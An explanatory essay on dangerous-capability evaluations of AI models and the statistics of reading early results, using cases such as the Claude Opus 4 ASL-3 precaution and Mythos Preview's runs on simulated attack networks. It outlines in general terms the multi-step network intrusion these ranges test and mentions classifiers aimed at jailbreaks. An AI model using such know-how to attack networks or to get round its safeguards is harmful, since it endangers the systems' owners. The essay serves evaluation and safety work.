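# Overreaction to early AI evaluation results, and the staged disclosure of dangerous capabilities

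## What a preliminary result is, and when a response to it is excessive

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and outside groups often run more afterwards. Governments, investors and journalists follow the results, and in several cases, most of them in 2026, they acted on an early number before anyone had checked it. Early numbers can be too high or too low, so people may respond too strongly and waste resources on a danger that doesn't exist, or respond too weakly and leave a real one in place. One way to publish a finding that is itself dangerous is staged disclosure, in which the finder releases it in steps and gives different audiences different levels of detail at different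 times.

### How the tests work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to release each model without restriction, with added safeguards, or not at all. Several large developers have since written policies along these lines. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

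Such policies usually depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger protections. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this directly, because testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Testers instead measure stand-ins, such as the share of hard virology questions a model answers correctly or how much better people plan with the model than without it. Someone still has to decide which score is worrying. According to a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the company internally calls the threshold the "red line". The "yellow line" is the test score past which the company can no longer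 rule out that the model has crossed the red line.

Developers do much of the testing themselves, often with contractors. Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and research groups such as Apollo Research. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often can only question a model and read its answers, without seeing its internals, and that they get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

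Short deadlines hurt elicitation, the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. How testers count attempts also matters a good deal. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic reported an average score of 0.45 out of 1 on a set of "creative biology" questions. Counting only the best of 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. The company preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. Anthropic also admits in its policy history that some of its earlier tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and says it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

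The model tested may also differ from the model released. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and scores vary between them. For one virology task, the Claude Opus 4 system card reports the highest score that any of several checkpoints reached.

Results often appear within days of a model's release, or on the same day. Developers run their own tests to help decide whether to release a model, and publish the results with it. Outsiders without early access can start only when the public does, but a computer can score a multiple-choice benchmark quickly. Some policies also put quick tests first. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with preliminary tests and moves on to in-depth ones, with full elicitation, only if the preliminary tests cannot rule out a danger. This saves effort, but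 a weak preliminary test can end the inquiry too early. However, Anthropic (2026), looking back on its policy, complained that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

### Preliminary results and two ways to misread them

A preliminary result is an evaluation result that people publish or act on before anyone has repeated it, reviewed it or compared it with a proper baseline. This does not depend on the size of the number or the reputation of the tester. Even a score in a polished system card is preliminary if nobody else has run the test.

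The most serious gap in a preliminary result can be the lack of a baseline. A model's danger depends on its uplift, which is what it lets someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow. A score of 60% on a set of virology questions is much less alarming if last year's free model scored 58%.

A response is an overreaction if it was stronger than the evidence and the stakes justified at the time, regardless of how things turned out. The definition includes stakes because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a large response.

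The opposite error is false reassurance, which means treating a weak or negative result as proof that a danger is absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows why this mistake is easy to make with rare failures. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts, and the question is whether its true rate of harmful answers is one in 1,000 prompts or one in 2,000. This result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who began with a 5% suspicion of the higher rate should end with about 3.9%. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would cut the suspicion from 5% to about 0.4%. A benchmark result with no failures is therefore good evidence about common failures but nearly worthless as evidence about rare ones, which may well include the catastrophic failures.

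### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that, based on experience with similar models, a new model has a 5% chance of having crossed a danger threshold. The test detects 80% of the models that have crossed it and wrongly flags 10% of those that have not. If the test flags the new model, the chance that it is dangerous is about 30%, much lower than the 80% or 90% that the test's accuracy might suggest.

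The easiest way to see this is to count. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are over the threshold, and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are safe, and the test flags 95 of those. That makes 135 flags, of which 40 are correct:

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

A clean result from the same test would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%, because 10 of the 865 models that the test clears are dangerous.

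Kaur does the same calculation in odds, multiplying the odds before the test by a likelihood ratio, which is the rate of flags among dangerous models divided by the rate among safe ones. Here the starting odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 19. The rate among dangerous models is useless without the rate among safe ones. If testers can coax harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and also from 90% of safe ones, succeeding with a model tells them nothing about whether it is dangerous.

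The starting figure matters as much as the test, and it is usually a guess. Someone who starts at 1% should move to about 7% on seeing this flag, and someone who starts at 20% should move to 67%, so two careful people can read the same result correctly and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

### When to act

What a 30% chance justifies depends on the step under discussion. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that the step would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the step. Then the rule is to act when

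*p* × *H* > *C*

or, dividing by *H*, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Quality engineers have a version of this. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) sets the highest acceptable probability of failure at the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the summed costs of a wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance. The two forms agree if a wrong rejection costs *C* and a wrong acceptance costs *H* − *C*, the net loss from having failed to act.

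In this invented example, the full harm from a dangerous model is 100 units. A filter that blocks dangerous questions would prevent 30 units of harm and has drawbacks worth 2 units. Taking the model off the market would prevent all 100 but has drawbacks worth 60. The table gives the expected gain from each step compared with doing nothing.

| | Chance the danger is real | Filter | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
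| Before the test | 5% | −0.5 | −55.0 |
| After a flag | 29.6% | +6.9 | −30.4 |
| After a clean result | 1.2% | −1.7 | −58.8 |

The flag makes the filter well worth using, when before it was slightly worse than doing nothing. Withdrawal is still a mistake. It is worse than doing nothing until the probability passes 60%, and better than the filter only above about 83%.

Reversibility affects *C*. If the developer can switch the filter off next month, a false alarm leads to a month of unnecessary filtering. A withdrawal, like the one the US government forced on Anthropic in June 2026, is reversible in principle, but customers can't recover the weeks they lost.

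The same arithmetic gives the value of more evidence. After the flag, the best available choice is the filter, worth 6.9 units. If the developer could find out immediately and with certainty whether the model was over the threshold, it would withdraw the model in the 29.6% of cases where it was, gaining 40 units each time, and do nothing in the rest. That averages 11.9 units, so certainty is worth 5 units more than acting on the flag alone. Real follow-ups, such as a second test of a different design, are neither certain nor instant, so they gain only part of the 5 units, minus any extra harm during the wait. But the developer can run the filter while the follow-up is under way.

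*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) estimates when follow-up measurements are worthwhile in a materials science screening problem. An extra measurement on each doubtful candidate was worthwhile as long as it cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. A wrong decision about a weapons risk does far more harm than one about a material, which is a reason to spend heavily on follow-up tests. However, a doubtful material does no damage while the laboratory is measuring it, whereas an AI model might do harm while it is being tested.

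### The Claude Opus 4 precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the company to apply the stricter level to any model it could not place sufficiently far below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was unsure it could rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

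The test results behind this were mixed. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but both averages had a margin of 13 points. Taking opposite ends of the two margins gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both limits. This crude calculation exaggerates the spread, but 2.53 was still not a clear pass, and Anthropic called it too close to rule the danger out.

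On a long virology task the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic would treat as a sign of ASL-3. On a second one it scored 0.72, in the range that called for further evaluation. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Other results were less worrying. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for its predecessor and a threshold for concern of 27. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

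Anthropic's response was fairly modest. It still put Claude Opus 4 on sale, with extra protections that it had started preparing after its previous model. It added classifiers, which are AI models that read questions and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. These were aimed mainly at jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic also tightened security against theft of the model. It expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions, and said it might lift the measures if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

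Even a few per cent chance of a mass-casualty weapon would justify this step, since its downsides are some computing time and some frustration for biologists. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, came to much the same view within weeks. They found that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they still thought Anthropic "largely justified". These two conclusions are consistent, because weak evidence can be enough to justify a step with small downsides.

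*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025, which is the closest thing available to hindsight. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the day, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

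Treating that as proof that the precaution was needless would be false reassurance. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.) When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold benefit, with no benefit still possible. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a larger benefit on computer-based biology problems, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. So far, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that mid-2025 models gave novices modest practical help in the laboratory. Anthropic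 describes the evidence on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity".

Even if a perfect study had later shown that Claude Opus 4 could never have helped anyone build a weapon, the precaution would not have been an overreaction, because nobody had that study in May 2025. In the worked example, the filter is the right response to all 135 flags, even though it is unnecessary for 95 of them. To avoid every unnecessary precaution, a developer would have to ignore the other 40 flags as well. Likewise, a company that releases a model despite a serious warning has made a bad decision, even if no harm follows.

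Hindsight is more useful for judging a long run of decisions than a single one. If a developer repeatedly estimates a 30% chance of danger and 20 independent alarms in a row prove false, its estimates are almost certainly too high, because a run like that would happen less than once in a thousand times if the risk were really 30% each time. Nobody yet has a record that long for AI models.

Some critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating from earlier promises just as it activated ASL-3. The accusation has some merit, since the policy history shows that on May 14, 2025, days before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The case against overreaction doesn't settle whether the precaution was strong enough,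 because it concerns only whether the evidence warranted one.

### Whether overreaction is the safer error

The case for tolerating early overreaction is that some harms are irreversible and evidence tends to arrive late. A pandemic cannot be undone, and releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download is nearly irreversible. A needless filter can be removed in an afternoon, so it seems sensible to accept many temporary errors of this kind to avoid a permanent one. The International AI Safety Report calls the problem of late evidence the "evidence dilemma", which the law firm Wiggin summarises as a choice between acting quickly on limited evidence, which could inhibit innovation, and waiting until it is too late to intervene.

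Under the rule, a larger *H* already lowers the probability at which a step becomes worthwhile, so a strong response to a small chance of catastrophe is not necessarily an overreaction. But if people treat *H* as unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any step. No model should then ever be released, whatever its test results, including models that would help defenders find flaws in their own networks.

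False alarms also do harm. In the worked example, withdrawing every flagged model would stop 40 dangerous models but also take 95 safe ones away from their users. Officials who have acted on several false alarms may also start to discount the next warning. How quickly that happens with AI is unknown, though Anthropic found that it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because it was unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds.

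The argument therefore depends largely on how much harm a step prevents and whether anyone will reverse it. *H* counts only the harm that the step avoids, so if a rival's model offers the same help, withdrawing this one prevents very little, however terrible the weapon. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures were provisional in May 2025 and still in force in February 2026. By then its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, and the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It considered the cost of the measures reasonable, so little was lost by keeping them. It also warned that one company might be unable to provide the protections for more capable models alone. When measures are that expensive, never lifting a provisional one would be a serious cost.

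## How chance and selection distort early numbers

Every test result comes from a limited number of attempts, and a second set of attempts would give a somewhat different result. The difference is usually small with thousands of attempts, but it can be large with only ten, which is how many some of the most widely reported results of 2026 were based on.

### Three completions in ten, then six

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to it and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach the database, the model must explore the network, steal login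 details, reverse-engineer software and move from machine to machine. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than many real networks because nobody is defending it and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed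 the second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that none of the other models completed Cooling Tower in 10 attempts each.

| | The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 0 of 10 |
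| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, May report | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |

The true rate is the share of attempts that a model would complete if AISI could run the test thousands of times. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65%. The lower limit is the true rate at which a model would complete 3 or more of the 10 attempts only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would complete 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The two Mythos intervals overlap from 26% to 65%.

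Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two results differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test starts from the fact that 9 of the 20 Mythos attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 those were. If the two versions are equally good, all of these are equally likely, and in 62,120 of them one version has at least three more completions than the other:

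62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for the change from 3 to 6 is far above that threshold.

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the newer version is no better, nor does it mean there is a 37% chance that the versions are equal. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each version should now think it about 90% likely that the newer one is better. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better, so "twice as good" is one possibility among many. The test was also too small to detect a doubling reliably. If the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each version would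 give a significant difference only about 12% of the time. AISI would have needed at least 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence. Across the two ranges, the newer version has 9 completions and the older has 3, and a version of the same test that keeps the ranges separate gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the newer version about 7 months ahead of the trend in earlier models, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The older version was very close to GPT-5.5. The newer version is therefore probably a good deal stronger, but the best evidence for this is the wider set of tests, and the doubling on The Last Ones adds little to it.

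The doubling also wasn't a change over time. AISI had tested an earlier checkpoint first, and according to Epoch AI, the version in the May report was the one Anthropic had already given its partners on April 7. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, nevertheless wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" a month after its launch. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* mentioned that partners had the newer version but gave the two scores without any margin of error. AISI warned readers not to treat any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

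### What the average number of steps adds

Counting steps includes partial progress that counting completions leaves out. This helps most in the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, but 3 completions in 10 attempts against 0 in 10 gives a p-value of 0.21, so completions alone don't show that it was better. If Opus 4.6 had a 10% chance of completing the attack on each attempt, it would still have about a 35% chance of failing all ten.

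Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps against 16 for Opus 4.6, but most of that lead came from three attempts. Those three, the only complete ones, account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total. Its seven failed attempts averaged only about 18.

The ten attempts are independent of one another, but the 32 steps within each attempt are not, because a model that gets stuck at step 12 also misses the next 20. With three attempts completing all 32 steps and the others averaging about 18, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is at least 2.2 steps. Treating the attempts as 320 separate results would understate it at about 0.8 steps. If the attempts by Opus 4.6 varied by the same amount, the lead of 6 steps would be about twice its own standard error, which is on the border of significance. That is stronger evidence than the completions give,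 though an attacker who gets through 18 of the 32 steps still hasn't completed the attack.

### Zero successes and repeated tries

When a model fails every attempt, people often conclude that it can't do the task. The most that ten failures can show is that the success rate is probably not high. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

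(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.26

After 0 of 10, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 26%. (The table gives 31% because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end.) The rule of three approximates this bound. If an event never occurs in *n* attempts, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule gives 30% for ten attempts, which is slightly too high, and 3% for 100, which is nearly exact. Kaur's benchmark found no harmful answers to 520 prompts, so the true failure rate could still be about one in 170. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts with no harmful answers.

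Mythos Preview's failure to complete the Cooling Tower range in April didn't show that industrial systems were safe from the model. The result was for a weaker version than the one partners already had. AISI had also pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

A low success rate is also less comforting if an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of failing ten times in a row, and so a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 50%. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that failing has no consequences for the attacker. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders, and then the chance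 of success in a single try would matter more.

Testers count repeated tries in different ways, which makes scores hard to compare. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports results on its own cyber ranges as "pass@16", meaning a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 5% chance of success per try would pass 56% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would almost always pass. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a reader who compares OpenAI's pass rate with a success rate per attempt will see what looks like a large jump in ability when there may be none.

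### Picking the best result

Chance errors usually cancel out over many results. They stop cancelling once people look only at the highest one.

Imagine ten equally good models that each have a true score of 50% on a test of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the truth, so the best model will show about 58%. The worst will show about 42%. A ranking of the ten would have a gap of some 15 points between top and bottom, all of it luck. If the testers gave the winner a new set of 100 questions, its expected score would be 50% again, and people might think that the model had got worse. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the winner would show only about 52%.

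The ten scores could equally come from ten checkpoints of one model, ten prompts, or ten attempts to draw out its best performance. Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest score among several checkpoints, as it did for one virology task with Claude Opus 4, is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a danger. But comparing that score with a single score for another model is misleading. Real checkpoints also differ in ability, so part of the gap between the best score and the average is usually genuine. Only a fresh test of the best checkpoint can separate that part from luck.

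Selection can mislead people even when everyone is honest. Suppose 20 outside groups test a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one group raises the alarm is 64%, and journalists will cover that group's result. Selection can also falsely reassure people. A company that runs ten equivalent tests of a dangerous skill and publishes only the lowest score would report 42% when the true score is 50%. To correct for this, readers need to know how many tests were run, including those with unremarkable results. AISI's April report was good in this respect because it described the failure on Cooling Tower as well as the success on The Last Ones.

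### Exaggeration in small studies

A related problem arises if only statistically significant results get attention. *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, describes this problem in research generally, but it applies readily to trials of what people can do with an AI model.

Suppose that access to a model truly raises people's success rate on a laboratory task by 5 percentage points, and that a trial compares 50 people who have the model with 50 who don't. If about half of each group succeeds, the standard error of the difference is 10 points. The measured difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 19.6 points, from zero. A trial that measured the true 5-point difference exactly would not reach significance, so any trial that does must have a large error.

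About 8% of such trials will find a statistically significant effect, and the differences they report will average about 24 points in size, nearly five times the true difference. Around one in eleven of these results will have the wrong sign, suggesting that the model makes people worse at the task. The other 92% of trials will find "no significant effect", which careless readers will take as proof that the model doesn't help.

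Larger trials reduce this exaggeration. With about 1,570 people in each group, 80% of trials would detect the 5-point effect, and the significant results would average 5.6 points. Most laboratory studies can't recruit that many people, and the trial by Hong and colleagues had 153. It is easier to publish every result whatever its p-value, as they did. This removes the exaggeration, which comes from reporting only significant results.

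Reporting only statistically significant differences would have badly distorted the AISI comparison. The older version had 3 completions, so the newer one would have needed 9 out of 10 for the difference to be significant. The public would have heard either nothing or that the success rate had tripled.

### Questions that are not independent

The formula for the standard error of a score assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Many tests break this assumption. For example, a reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong.

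*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error for related questions and measures the effect. The corrected formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, equal to the product of the two scores' differences from the average. If the questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times as large as the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

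Asking the same question many times also has limits, because it reduces the effect of luck on each question's score but adds no new questions. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions varies evenly, endless repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

AISI's ten attempts were all on one simulated network, The Last Ones. Another thousand would measure Mythos Preview's success rate on that network very precisely, but would not show how it would do on a different company's network. The interval from 7% to 65% reflects only chance variation between attempts. Any statement about networks in general rests on two simulated networks, where the newer version scored 60% and 30%.

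Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question when they answer the same questions. Both tend to do poorly on the same questions, so much of the noise cancels. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. In one of Miller's examples, an invented model called Dreadnought beats another, Galleon, by about 3 points on each of two tests and loses the third by 2.5, so Dreadnought looks better overall. After the corrections, the only significant difference is Galleon's win, which came on a test with 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's wins came on a test with just 164.

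Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions under fairly favourable assumptions. A test with 198 questions and one answer to each can reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Collecting ten answers to each question lowers that threshold to about 7.5 points. Few headlines about one model overtaking another involve gaps that large. *evalci* (2026) points out that when the same model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

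### Stopping when the result looks good

The intervals above also assume that the testers decided in advance how many attempts to make. If they instead stop when they like the results so far, they distort the numbers.

In an extreme case, a tester runs a model until it first succeeds, then stops and reports the success rate so far. If the true rate is 30%, the first attempt will succeed three times out of ten, and the tester will report 100%. A first success on the second attempt gives a report of 50%, on the third 33%, and so on. Over many such tests, the reported rate averages 52%, even though the attempts were fair and counted correctly.

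Stopping after failure causes the opposite error. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a tester who gives up after three failed attempts has about a one-in-three chance of concluding that the model can't do it. Testers are tempted to stop early when time is short, and outside testers often get only a few days.

Checking for significance along the way is a milder version of the same fault. When there is no real difference, a researcher who tests once, at the end, has a 5% chance of a false positive. Checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 14%, and ten checks raise it to about 19%. Statistical methods can allow for repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, but the simplest protection is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and say so. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten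 attempts each on The Last Ones. Equal numbers would be less likely if AISI had stopped testing each model at a convenient moment.

### How long a task can a model complete?

Perhaps the most quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR gives a model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

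For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that point was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quoted a written comment by David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval stretches much further up than down because the set had too few tasks that were hard for Opus 4.6. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails, but Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has few very long tasks, and that for many of these METR had only a guess at how long a human would take. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

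Cotra, who works at METR, still changed her mind because of the 12-hour estimate. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by early March she thought this was much too low. Her revision was reasonable even though the estimate was noisy, because even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was slightly above the estimate of about five hours for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. But the Opus 4.5 estimate was also very uncertain, so the two figures can't establish how fast the horizon was growing.

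AISI hit the same ceiling with its own time horizons for hacking tasks, which it measures at an 80% chance of success. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if those six are a random sample of long hacking tasks, this result is compatible with a model that can do only 61% of such tasks. It is also compatible with a model that can do all of them, or even tasks ten times as long.

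Choices in the analysis also matter. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. *How to game the METR plot* criticises people who drew large conclusions about the future of AI from "just 14 samples" in one range of task lengths. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR estimated at 59 minutes in 2025. The model completed almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, which would suggest a longer horizon. But it completed none of those lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

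The human completion times are uncertain too, but METR treats them as exact when it calculates its intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

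The trend is much steadier than the individual points. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% under every variation. AISI estimated in February 2026 that its hacking horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An error that shifts every horizon by the same proportion, such as overestimating all human times by the same proportion, does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it. ErnestScribbler suspects such an error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but could not test this without more data.

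Even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, some doublings can also reflect larger gains in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took a much larger one. Someone who saw only the first increase would have overestimated how fast AI was improving.

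Adding longer tasks is the obvious way to narrow the wide intervals, and METR has done so twice. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new figures generally fell within the old intervals, which suggests that those intervals had represented the uncertainty accurately. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Computers can't score such work, so an expert has to assess each result,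 and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

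## How test design exaggerates or hides a capability

More attempts reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct an error built into the test. A model might be able to complete half of a set of tasks given enough time, but only 30% in a test that stops it early. With ten attempts, the testers might see 3 completions and calculate a 95% interval from 7% to 65%, which includes the true figure of 50%. With a thousand attempts, they would see about 300 completions and be far more confident in the result, but the interval would run from 27% to 33% and exclude the true figure.

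The average squared error of a measured success rate is

*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *b* is the built-in error, *p* is the rate under the conditions of the test and *n* is the number of attempts. In this example *b* is 20 percentage points. The typical error (the square root of the whole expression) is about 25 points with ten attempts and 20 points with a thousand, and no number of attempts will bring it below 20.

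### Missing baselines

One way to exaggerate a danger is to leave out the comparison. Uplift is a difference between two measurements:

uplift = performance with the model − performance with existing tools

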